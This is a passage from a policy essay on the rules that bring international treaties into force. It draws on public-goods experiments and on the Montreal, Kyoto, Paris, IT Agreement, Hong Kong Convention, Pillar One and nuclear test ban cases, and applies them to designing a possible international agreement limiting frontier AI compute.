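| Kosfeld and colleagues, return 0.65 | 4 | 60% | 87% | 71% |
| Detemple and Kosfeld | 4 | 39% | 83% | 60% |
| Detemple and Kosfeld | 8 | 15% | 90% | 32% |
| Detemple and Kosfeld | 12 | 11% | 77% | 24% |
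| McEvoy and colleagues, all contributions useful | 6 | 85% | 94% | 80% |

The main reason was the veto, which let any volunteer block the coalition. Each player started with 10 points. If eleven of the twelve formed a coalition, each member would earn 21 points and the outsider 32. When eleven players volunteered, 90% of them voted to go ahead, but the coalition formed only 28% of the time. This is close to the 31% expected if each of the eleven independently had a 90% chance of voting yes. About a fifth of players always voted against coalitions that included at least three quarters of the group but not everyone, though nearly all of these players voted yes when everyone had volunteered. At least one such player was present in 42% of the groups of four and 90% of the groups of twelve.

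Volunteers can reject a nearly complete coalition to pressure an outsider to join, but this worked less well in larger groups. After such a rejection, an outsider volunteered in the next round 45% of the time in groups of four and 28% of the time in larger groups. All the players volunteered in 37% of attempts in groups of four but only 2% in groups of twelve.

*Public-Goods Games with Endogenous Institution-Formation* (2017) tests the effect of removing the veto by comparing unanimity with a plurality vote in larger groups. Under plurality voting, players started fewer coalitions but were more likely to complete the ones they started, and contributions did not change significantly.

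An AI agreement that depends on the United States, China and a few chipmaking states resembles the experimental groups of four more than the groups of twelve. This supports requiring ratification only from states whose absence would defeat the agreement. Also requiring many minor states to ratify would give each of them a veto and add little coverage.

### Commitments that members choose themselves

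Finus's model suggests that a coalition can attract more members by asking less of them. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) tested this idea in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. As theory predicts, few players joined when the terms required members to do what was best for the coalition as a whole. Contrary to theory, weaker terms did not attract more players.

Players were more willing to join when members negotiated their own terms and settled on the smallest contribution that all would accept. In a later paper, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), the same economists again found that more players joined when members chose the commitment, but there was a trade-off between how many joined and how much they committed. Detemple and Kosfeld cite the 2014 experiment, which used groups of ten, as evidence that chosen commitments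 do no better overall than a requirement to give everything.

Groups did best, often coming close to the efficient total, when the experimenters required everyone to take part in setting the common minimum. No one can require states to take part, but including a reluctant state in the drafting might make it more likely to accept the result. The voting rule within a coalition seems to matter less. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares unanimity, qualified majorities and simple majorities, and finds no significant difference in the players' total welfare.

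### Known and unknown danger points

In most of these experiments, each contribution helps a little. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) instead studies a disaster that occurs if the group's total contribution falls below a threshold.

Suppose ten players have 20 chips each, and each will lose the equivalent of 30 chips unless the group gives up at least 100. If the other nine have given 90, the tenth will give 10 to avoid losing 30. Barrett writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". The players still have to coordinate. Nobody can reach 100 alone, so everyone giving nothing is also a stable outcome.

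Now suppose the trigger point could be anywhere between 50 and 150, with equal probability. Within that range, each additional chip given reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.3 chips to the giver and 3 chips to the group. The group should give 150, but uncertainty brings back the free-rider problem, because each player would rather keep the chip and let others give.

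The experiment supports this reasoning. The vast majority of groups that knew the trigger point gave enough to avoid disaster, but cooperation collapsed when groups were unsure where it was. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not cause such a collapse. States could therefore disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be and still cooperate, as long as they agreed on what would cause it.

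A little uncertainty about the trigger point does not remove the incentive to give. In the ten-player example, if the trigger point lies between 90 and 110 chips, one more chip reduces the risk by five percentage points. That is worth 1.5 chips to the giver, so players have reason to keep giving until the total reaches 110. The dividing line is a range of 30 chips. With a wider range, the giver gains less than one chip per chip given. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested groups on both sides of such a line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it.

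Nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and this uncertainty is probably large enough to undermine cooperation on an AI agreement. Players in the experiments do particularly badly when they do not know even the odds of each possible danger threshold. Governments considering AI are closer to that position. Early offers to contribute and an equal split of the burden help somewhat.

Some experiments are more encouraging. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) found that groups facing an uncertain trigger point contributed more than groups facing gradual damage with no trigger point. Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2017), in *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, let players with different costs vote on a list of what each would contribute. The vote required unanimity but was not binding. Even with an uncertain trigger point, groups frequently agreed on the best total. Discussing totals may be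 less useful than considering a single proposal that specifies everyone's share. Verbal agreement is still a weak guide to action under uncertainty, since players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments pledged less than they had proposed and then gave less than they had pledged.

A treaty could create a known trigger point by setting a compute limit and penalizing violations. States would then need to agree only on where the penalty starts. But they would have to believe that the penalty would be enforced, whereas a natural disaster requires no enforcement.

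These experiments also model the danger as an additive problem, so the other players can make up for one who gives too little, which would be impossible in a weakest-link problem.

### Linking cooperation to trade

Trade penalties can make joining an agreement worthwhile once enough states impose them. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that linking trade to efforts such as limiting climate change creates, at best, a coordination game of this kind.

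*The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022) uses theory and an experiment to compare two ways of creating the link. Players decide either separately, without commitment, or through an agreement that binds them. The theory implies that separate decisions are an unreliable way to reach the better outcome. For frontier AI, a chip-supplying state that acts alone in cutting off sales to countries outside the agreement may lose business to other suppliers and change nothing. An agreement that commits all the main suppliers at once would remove that risk.

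### Students and states

Participants in these experiments lost little money by refusing a coalition. In Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of twelve, a student who blocked a coalition of eleven gave up 11 points, worth €6.60. Only one of the 20 rounds counted for payment, so the expected cost was 33 cents. A government that believed its country's survival was at stake might be much more willing to tolerate a free rider. However, the Dutch government's scientific council advised it in 2006 not to stick too closely to the Kyoto climate targets, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified the protocol. Kosfeld and colleagues cite this as a sign that fairness affects governments too.

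The laboratory results are probably too optimistic because the players are not rivals. An outsider in these games earns more than the members but cannot use the extra points against them. Rivalry between states would give members a reason to refuse this arrangement even if they cared nothing about fairness. The players are also equal or nearly equal, whereas a few states hold most of the world's AI compute.

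Most of the coalitions also had perfect enforcement. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, the computer took each member's contribution. McEvoy and colleagues (2008) instead let members cheat and made them pay for enforcement. Total contributions fell, partly because many members cheated and partly because the cost raised the number of members needed for a stable coalition. Contributions rose significantly when the coalition could form only if everyone joined.

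## Treaties that start at a share of the regulated activity: Montreal, Kyoto, shipping and trade

A treaty's share rule sets minimum participation as a share of the regulated activity, rather than as a number of players, as in laboratory experiments. The best-known example is in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Since it took effect, the world has phased out more than 98% of its consumption of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The Montreal Protocol*, a summary by the American climate policy group C2ES.

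### Eleven ratifications and two-thirds of consumption

The protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used to put out fires. Both destroy the stratospheric ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) sets two main conditions for starting on 1 January 1989. At least eleven states had to ratify, and together they had to account for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. If states met the conditions later, the treaty would start 90 days after they did.

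Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so CFCs that a country made for export did not count towards its share. A few rich economies consumed most of the world's CFCs. The United States and the twelve-nation European Community each used a little under 30% of the total, Japan about 11% and the Soviet Union about 10%. China and India together used only a few per cent.

The number of ratifications was the easier condition to meet. Twelve states had ratified by 17 October 1988, and sixteen by mid-November, including the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. On the rough shares above, those sixteen accounted for about 55% of consumption, still too little to meet the other condition. The European Community and seven of its members then ratified together on 16 December, sixteen days before the deadline. By 1 January 1989, 29 states and the Community had ratified, accounting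 for a little over 80% of consumption.

The United States had ratified the Montreal Protocol in April 1988, but it had no obligations under it until the Europeans joined. The first limit, a freeze on CFCs at 1986 levels, applied from July 1989. A 20% cut was to follow from July 1993 and a 50% cut from July 1998.

### Why the treaty looked back to 1986

The Montreal Protocol uses 1986 as the base year both for weighing ratifications and for setting each country's limits. Negotiators finished the text in September 1987, when governments could no longer change how much they had consumed in 1986. If they had chosen a future year, a state could have made more CFCs before then to give its ratification more weight in bringing the treaty into force and to get a looser limit afterwards.

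The limits on developing countries show that this danger was real. Their baseline was their average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms a head, whichever was lower. DeSombre (2000) reports in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that some developing countries, particularly the major producers, increased their consumption until the freeze took effect. This was legal, and it raised the level at which the freeze would hold them. In 1996 China applied for international funding to convert one halon plant while it was building others.

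A past baseline is a problem for states that have already committed to growth. The Montreal Protocol let a country add to its 1986 production the output of plants already under construction or contract by the day of signing, if its national legislation had provided for them before 1987. The clause suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan already included new plants.

Measurement was also rough. Members did not have to report their 1986 figures until after they joined, so whoever checked the two-thirds condition had to work from estimates. The clause on entry into force also mentions only "consumption", without specifying how to add different chemicals together. Elsewhere the treaty weights each chemical by its power to destroy ozone, so that a tonne of CFC-11 counts as one and a tonne of halon-1301 as ten, much as analysts convert AI chips to H100-equivalents. Nobody needed to settle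 whether this weighting applied, because countries with 80% of consumption had joined, but at 66% or 67% the choice of method could have decided whether the treaty became law.

### Trade with outsiders

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in stages. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. They then had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those from non-members too. From 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members.

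For the other members, an accounting rule discouraged such exports. A member could normally subtract exports from its recorded consumption, but from 1993 it could not subtract exports to outsiders, so if it sold outsiders 1,000 tonnes, it had 1,000 tonnes less for its own factories.

A further ban would have covered goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Barrett writes that experts found this impracticable and members never adopted it. Members also never needed to carry out their threat to restrict trade, because it changed behaviour in advance. According to the summary of his explanation in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, until staying out was hardly worthwhile.

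Two other clauses made joining more attractive than waiting. A state that joined late immediately had to meet the limits the first members faced by then, so delaying gave it no extra time to comply. A state that never joined could avoid the import bans if the members found that it fully complied with the limits and had supplied the data to prove it. The bans targeted uncontrolled production, which threatened the ozone layer.

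DeSombre points out a weakness in the trade limits. A country that imported its CFCs had to join to be sure of its supply, but a country that made its own did not. If enough producers stayed out, they could form a trading bloc and supply the other outsiders. Of the developing countries that produced CFCs, only Mexico signed at first.

### Bringing in China and India

The Montreal Protocol could start without China and India, but it needed them to succeed. Forecasters at the time expected the two countries to account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. The original terms gave developing countries ten extra years to meet each limit, provided their annual consumption stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. That would have allowed China, which then had 1.1 billion people, to consume up to 330,000 tonnes a year, more than the United States consumed in 1986.

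Suppose world consumption in 1986 is 100 units. If members account for 82 units and halve their use, while outsiders double their 18, the total falls only to 77. If every country halved its use, the total would fall to 50.

Extra time did not persuade the big producers to join. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled in testimony to the US Senate (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*) that an Indian diplomat had told him ozone was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution". Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only large CFC users in the developing world that had joined by the time of the talks on the first major revision.

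Sixty countries renegotiated the treaty in London in June 1990, according to a law-review history by Gallagher. They created a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poor countries' extra compliance costs. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group. DeSombre writes that China joined the treaty immediately and India followed in 1992. Rich countries had paid more than $847 million into the fund by early 1999 and over $2.5 billion by 2009.

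*Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a Policy Exchange pamphlet by Barrett, explains why the payments and the trade threat worked better together. Because of the payments, a poor country lost nothing by joining, while the trade threat meant it would lose something by staying out. The threat was also more legitimate because poor countries had had a say in the terms.

### How much the threshold contributed

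The threshold reassured the states that ratified first. American chemical companies expected strict rules at home whatever happened abroad, and they wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) classes threshold clauses as provision-point mechanisms, which work like a fundraising appeal that collects pledges only if their total reaches a target.

The trade limits did much less to move the largest reluctant party, the European Community, which Benedick describes as the main opponent of controls during the negotiations. The limits could not apply to the Community until the treaty was in force, and the treaty could hardly take effect without it, since everyone else together had only about 72% of consumption. Europe ratified for other reasons, one of which may have been new scientific evidence. In March 1988, midway between the signing and the European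 ratifications, an international scientific panel showed that ozone had already thinned over the populated northern hemisphere.

A few companies made most of the chemicals, chiefly DuPont in the United States and ICI, Atochem and Hoechst in Europe, and they had considerable influence. Benedick's team once came across an official European negotiating instruction on Atochem's letterhead. But these companies were also the best placed to make replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. An alliance of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986, before formal talks began.

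Historians disagree about whether substitutes made the Montreal Protocol possible or resulted from it. Dialogue Earth argues that progress on alternatives began long before the signing and made agreement easier for governments. DeSombre answers this kind of argument by noting that DuPont, which had replaced CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, stopped looking for other substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Many of the replacements cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so nobody would have developed them unless customers had to buy them. DeSombre's chronology is more persuasive for refrigeration and electronics, and Dialogue Earth's is more persuasive for spray cans. Under either account, companies had good reason to think that substitutes were within reach.

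The Montreal Protocol's original limits were too weak. Scientists soon found that stabilising chlorine in the atmosphere, without reducing it, would make the Antarctic ozone loss permanent. Members could tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone six months later, even those who had voted against, so they did not have to collect ratifications again. They replaced a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s with a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries.

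These votes originally had a share rule too, which required the majority to represent at least half of the members' total consumption. As some members gave up CFCs, the rule would have given more weight to those that had not. The London revision replaced it with a requirement for separate majorities of rich and poor countries.

Even near-universal membership did not mean complete coverage. In the mid-1990s, industry estimated that up to 20% of the CFCs in use had been smuggled. An American government scientist warned that 10% cheating could stop CFC levels in the stratosphere from falling. DeSombre expected smuggling to fade as old car air conditioners wore out.

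The threshold probably helped get the rich producers to ratify at about the same time, but the trade limits, the fund and the prospect of substitutes did most to bring in everyone else. Other treaties have used similar thresholds with much less success.

### The blocking share

Suppose a treaty can start only when the states that have ratified it account for at least X% of some activity. A state with more than (100 − X)% of that activity can block the treaty by refusing to ratify, because the other states together have less than X%. A state can therefore block a treaty with a two-thirds threshold if it has more than a third of the activity, and one with a 90% threshold if it has more than 10%.

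A higher threshold also lets more states hold a veto at once. Under a two-thirds threshold, a state needs more than a third of the total to block the treaty alone, and at most two states can have that much. Under a 90% threshold, it needs only more than a tenth, and as many as nine states can have that. In 1987 no single state had a third of CFC consumption, but under a 90% rule the United States and Japan could each have stopped the Montreal Protocol alone.

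Each refusal lowers the share another state needs to block the treaty. If the treaty needs states with X% of the regulated activity to enter into force, and states with R% have already refused, any other state with more than (100 − X − R)% can block it alone.

| Agreement | Share rule | Adopted | In force | Single-state blocking share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information Technology Agreement | About 90% of world trade in the products | December 1996 | July 1997 | About 10% |
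| Paris | 55 parties, 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 | 45% |
| Montreal | 11 parties, two-thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 | 33.3% |
| Kyoto | 55 parties, 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 CO2 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 45% |
| Hong Kong (ship recycling) | 15 states, 40% of shipping tonnage, minimum recycling capacity | May 2009 | June 2025 | 60% of tonnage |
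| Pillar One (tax) | 600 of 1,000 points | Not adopted | Not in force | 400 points |

The agreement that required the largest share of the regulated activity took effect fastest, and the one that required the smallest took sixteen years. Negotiators can set a high threshold if the states needed to meet it want what the treaty offers, but even a low threshold may not help if those states don't.

### Kyoto after the American withdrawal

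The Kyoto Protocol capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. In 1990, the United States emitted 36.1% of those countries' CO2, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5%, Germany 7.4% and Canada 3.3%. The treaty needed ratification by countries with 55% of these emissions to take effect, so none of the five could have blocked it alone when the negotiations ended.

In March 2001 the United States rejected the treaty. The other countries had 63.9% of the emissions counted, only 8.9 points more than they needed. Russia could now block the treaty alone, and Japan and Canada could do so together. All three won easier limits through a generous allowance for carbon absorbed by their land and forests. Policy Exchange describes this as accepting smaller cuts in return for higher participation. Barrett reports that Canada and Japan also worried about losing industry to countries without limits,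 so the share rule was not the only cause.

Japan ratified on 4 June 2002, and Australia, with 2.1%, refused the next day. Australia's refusal cut the margin to 6.8 points, so Japan could have blocked the treaty alone if it had not already ratified. The countries that had ratified then accounted for about 44%, and only Russia was large enough to close the gap. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, raising the total to 61.6%, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

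Russia gave up very little in return. Its limit was its 1990 level of emissions, but Soviet industry had since collapsed, and its 2005 emissions were 28.7% below the limit. It could sell the difference to countries that were over their limits, without anyone emitting less. A share rule gives the most power to states that are still undecided near the end, and a state that adds a lot to the measured share may contribute almost nothing to the treaty's goal.

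The measure covered only industrialised countries, which produced roughly 60% of the world's CO2 in 1990, so 61.6% of their emissions was about 37% of the world total. Ratification did not guarantee compliance. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but up to 2006 they were 28% above that target, and its government had stopped trying to meet it.

The choice of 1990 also made national promises hard to compare. Between 1990 and 2007, emissions fell by 4% in the European Union's fifteen older members and by 25% in the twelve newer ones, most of them former communist states whose heavy industry had collapsed. Any target measured from 1990 was therefore easier for the enlarged union than for the United States, whose emissions had risen. A bill that passed the US House in 2009 set a target of 20% below 2005 levels. American emissions had grown by 16% from 1990 to 2005,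 so this was a cut of only about 7% from 1990 levels (0.80 × 1.16 = 0.93).

### Paris and the Information Technology Agreement

The Paris Agreement has almost the same thresholds as Kyoto, but it counts the whole world's emissions. It used the latest figure each country had reported by the time negotiators adopted the text, rather than a single base year. That made China's share 20.1%, based on 2005 emissions, and the American share 17.9%, based on 2013 emissions. A more recent figure for China would have been considerably larger.

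No country could block the agreement alone, and even China and the United States could not have done so together. It took effect in under eleven months, probably mainly because each country sets its own target. Barrett writes about Kyoto that the easy way to get countries to join a treaty and comply with it is to ask them to change very little.

The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, and the agreement has stayed in force. Under general treaty law, a treaty does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force. An AI agreement that depended on 90% coverage would need a separate clause to cover what happens if a large member leaves.

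The Information Technology Agreement abolished tariffs on computers, semiconductors and telecommunications equipment. The governments that announced it in December 1996 accounted for a little over 80% of world trade in these products, and they agreed to go ahead only if others brought the total to about 90% by 1 April 1997. Enough joined in time, and the first tariff cuts followed in July.

Members gave the lower tariffs to every country in the World Trade Organization, including those that kept their own tariffs. The 90% rule limited this free riding to about a tenth of the trade. The United States, the European Union and Japan each had more than 10% of that trade, so any of them could have blocked the agreement, but all three had large electronics industries that wanted it. Cutting a tariff also makes components cheaper at home, so a member benefits from its own concession. A state that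 restrains its AI developers may see no such immediate benefit.

### A rule with two kinds of capacity

The Hong Kong Convention sets safety and environmental standards for breaking up old ships. It needs both the countries where owners register ships and the countries that dismantle them, which are mostly different. *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force*, from the United Nations shipping agency IMO, gives three conditions for the treaty to take effect: fifteen states, 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, and recycling capacity equal to at least 3% of the members' own fleet.

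The third condition becomes harder to meet as fleets join. When a registry with 200 million tons of shipping joins, it brings the members closer to 40% but also raises the recycling capacity they need by 6 million tons. The shipbreaking countries therefore had more leverage than the size of their fleets would suggest.

Bangladesh, a major shipbreaker, and Liberia, a major registry, joined on the same day in June 2023, which met the remaining conditions. Bureau Veritas (2023), a company that inspects ships, put the totals at 22 states, 45.81% of tonnage and 3.31% for recycling capacity, only about a tenth more capacity than needed. The convention took effect two years later, as its terms required. It now has 24 parties, which include four major recycling countries and account for 57.15% of tonnage, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force*.

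An AI agreement could copy this structure by requiring one share of installed compute and another of chip production. That would prevent the treaty from taking effect without the states that make the chips. It would also give a second group of states a veto, and the Hong Kong Convention took fourteen years to get enough ratifications from both groups.

### A tax treaty that needs the United States

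Pillar One is a plan from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to let governments tax some of the profits that the largest multinationals make from customers in their territory. The draft treaty gives each government points according to how many of the affected companies have their headquarters there. Governments holding 600 of the 1,000 points must ratify it. The United States has 486, according to *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* on OECD Pillars, a website that follows the negotiations.

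If every government except the United States ratified, they would have 514 points, 86 short of the threshold. The plan could take effect without the United States only if the threshold were 514 or lower. The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, so 34 of its 100 members could stop the plan from taking effect in any country.

The negotiators presumably had little choice, because a treaty on taxing multinationals would leave out much of what it was meant to tax if it didn't cover the American ones. But the rule also makes every other country wait for the US legislature. The final text was due in June 2024, and Bloomberg Tax's *Pillar One of Global Tax Reform Faces a Tipping Point in 2025* reported that it was still unpublished. EY's *Pillar One Update from Co-chairs of Inclusive Framework on BEPS* (2025) describes issues that remained open that January. A week later, President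 Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States.

### Writing a share rule for compute

AI compute changes hands and grows far faster than anything these treaties measured. The Montreal Protocol took effect two years after the end of its base year, which did little harm because CFC consumption changed slowly. The stock of AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the chips counted in a base year would be only 16% of the total two years later. A state that had 10% of the original stock and bought a quarter of the chips added since would then hold about 23% of the total, but its share under the treaty would still be 10%.

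A future count would be more accurate, but it would reward states for buying chips before the date, as the 1995–97 baseline rewarded CFC producers. It would probably be better to use a count from the recent past and set a short deadline. The Information Technology Agreement gave governments less than four months to reach its threshold. If states missed the deadline for an AI treaty, the treaty could require a new count, though that would again give them a reason to stock up on chips.

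Somebody also has to certify the shares. *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre*, from the United Nations trade-law commission (UNCITRAL), discusses a proposal to start the centre once it has 20 ratifications and $4.5 million in promised contributions. The official who receives ratifications normally just counts them, and the paper notes that checking the money falls outside that job. Checking chips would be much harder, because states have reasons to hide them. The Pillar One draft lists each government's points in an annex, which avoids later arguments. An AI treaty could do the same, but the negotiators would have to agree on the numbers first.

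Parts of Montreal's trade rules would transfer well to an AI agreement. If each member had a quota of new chips, any chips it sold to non-members could count against that quota. A non-member that accepted inspections and kept to the limits could buy chips without signing. It would be harder to reproduce the market for substitutes, which gave CFC makers something else to sell. A treaty might create such a market if it required safer AI systems, but not if it halted development.

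An AI agreement differs from these treaties most in the harm that the uncovered share could do. When the Montreal Protocol began, countries outside it accounted for just under a fifth of CFC consumption, and everyone still benefited from the limits on the rest. If a similar share of AI compute were uncovered, an outsider with a small part of it could train a dangerous system even while every member kept to the rules.

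## Treaties that need named states: the nuclear test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Negotiators who need particular states to join can list them by name instead of setting a share. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans every nuclear explosion, lists 44 states that must all ratify it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, named only three and took effect within two years.

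### A list of 44

The test ban treaty takes effect 180 days after every state listed in its Annex 2 has ratified it. According to NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), Annex 2 lists states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996 and took part in that year's session. They also had to appear in the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) table of power reactors or its table of research reactors.

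Because a research reactor was enough to qualify, the list includes Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire as well as the United States and Russia. The list is also fixed, so the United Arab Emirates' ratification does not count toward bringing the treaty into force, even though the country now runs nuclear power plants.

The negotiators cared most about eight states. Five were the recognised nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The others were India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons programmes and had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that covered only these eight. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) reports that Egypt and other Arab states would accept nothing that seemed to legitimise Israel's nuclear status, and that India and Israel complained of being singled out. A longer list based on reactors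 avoided singling out the eight, but it also gave 36 other states a veto.

### How India got a veto it had not asked for

Governments initially disagreed about how many states, and which ones, had to ratify the test ban treaty before it took effect. Japan thought 30 ratifications would be enough, while Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. The United States wanted to require at least the five nuclear-weapon states. Britain, Russia and China insisted on India, Israel and Pakistan as well, and Pakistan and Egypt supported them.

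Johnson, who had campaigned for a test ban and reported on the talks from Geneva, gives their likely motives. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia wanted to be sure that China would join, and China might have stayed out if India did. Britain's ambassador argued that requiring a simple number of states would not guarantee that the countries that mattered would join. British officials also thought a strict rule would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, and that India would then hate to be alone outside the treaty. Pakistan did vote for the treaty, but it would not sign before India.

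India's prime minister had called for a halt to testing in 1954. By 1996 India wanted the treaty to take effect only once all its members had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. Otherwise, it argued, a ban would preserve the lead of the five nuclear-weapon states, which could keep refining their weapons with computer simulations. Many delegations saw the demand as preparation for refusing to sign, since India also wanted to keep its own nuclear options open.

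The chair of the test ban talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, first proposed requiring ratification by the states that would host the main monitoring stations, reasoning that hosts were already partly committed. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the planned network. An AI agreement could make the same mistake if it gave special legal weight to the states that let inspectors into their data centres.

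On 20 June India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said India would not sign the treaty. She indicated that India would let others adopt it as long as they did not make Indian ratification a condition, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). Ramaker offered a four-stage formula the same day to avoid a permanent Indian veto, but Britain and Russia rejected it immediately. Eight days later he tabled the list of 44 states, which included India. India then blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

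The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* calls the clause a "fateful strategic error". But leaving India off the list would not have been enough, as comparing the other proposals with today's ratifications shows.

| Proposal | Ratifications required | Met today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | Any 30 states | Yes |
| Australia and Indonesia | Any 60 states | Yes |
| Sweden | 40 states, including the five nuclear-weapon states | No: China, Russia and the United States are missing |
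| Iran | 65 of 68 states with nuclear technology | No: at least nine are missing |
| Final text | All 44 listed states | No: nine are missing |

Of these rules, only the two that required a simple number of states would have been met. Iran's rule allowed three exceptions, but nine states are now missing. States might have behaved differently under another rule. China and Russia might have refused to sign a treaty that could take effect without India. Johnson doubts that Russia would have refused. A former American official told her of a memo in which Moscow suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states could conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others.

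### Waiting for one another

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the test ban treaty on 7 July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. This brought the treaty no closer to taking effect, because Tonga is not one of the 44 named states that must ratify it first. Of those 44, 35 have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

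The 35 ratifications cover 80% of the list but only two of the nine states with nuclear weapons, Britain and France. As with the shares in Kyoto, a treaty can score high on its legal measure while covering little of the activity that matters.

The US Senate rejected the CTBT by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and several other governments have used American inaction as a reason to wait. According to Johnson (2018), in *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force*, Chinese officials told her in Beijing in October 2012 that they had seriously considered ratifying first, hoping to influence the American debate. They decided against it because China would lose its leverage, as they believed Russia had by ratifying in 2000. Indian officials wanted the United States and China to ratify the treaty before reconsidering it themselves, and Pakistan was waiting for India.

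Requiring every state to ratify makes ratification decisive only for the last state to decide, not for each state as in the ten-state model. While nine ratifications are missing, a state that ratifies gives up bargaining leverage and gets nothing in return until the other eight ratify too.

A longer list of required states makes it less likely that all of them will ratify, even if none of them bargains. If each state independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be 77% for a list of five states but only 10% for a list of 44.

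In November 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty, saying it wanted to "mirror" the American position. It remains a signatory, so the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, considers it still obliged not to act against the treaty's purpose. If the treaty had been in force, leaving would have been harder, because Russia would have had to give six months' notice and state which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

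President Trump suggested in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said this did not mean explosive tests (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). On 31 October the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the test ban treaty and the halt to testing. Kimball (2025) writes that the administration has declared it will not seek ratification. By September 2026 the administration had taken no active steps that year towards an explosive test, according to *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), though Kimball, who heads the association, believed the White House was still exploring its options.

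### What works without legal force

The signatories began building the treaty's institutions without waiting for it to enter into force. They set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and its staff began work in Vienna the following March. The commission runs a network that monitors for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

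The test ban's monitoring network already works. When North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, more than 20 stations detected it and signatories received an automatic preliminary analysis within two hours, even though only about 60% of the network existed then.

Countries have also almost stopped testing. Giacomo reports in *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* that there have been 2,056 explosions worldwide since 1945. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017.

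It is hard to judge how much credit the treaty deserves. Russia, the United States and France had announced halts to testing before the negotiations began, although France broke its own in 1995. American officials also say that the United States can maintain its weapons without test explosions. But China tested during the talks and stopped when it signed, and weapons scientists in several countries told Johnson that they would have wanted more tests without the treaty. The treaty probably turned temporary halts into an established practice that was hard to abandon.

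On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. This matters most in the current dispute, because the network might miss a very small explosion and so cannot settle whether China or Russia has cheated. If the treaty were in force, a member could request an inspection, and inspectors could go to the test site if at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members agreed. For now inspectors can only practise, and the commission planned a full field exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014.

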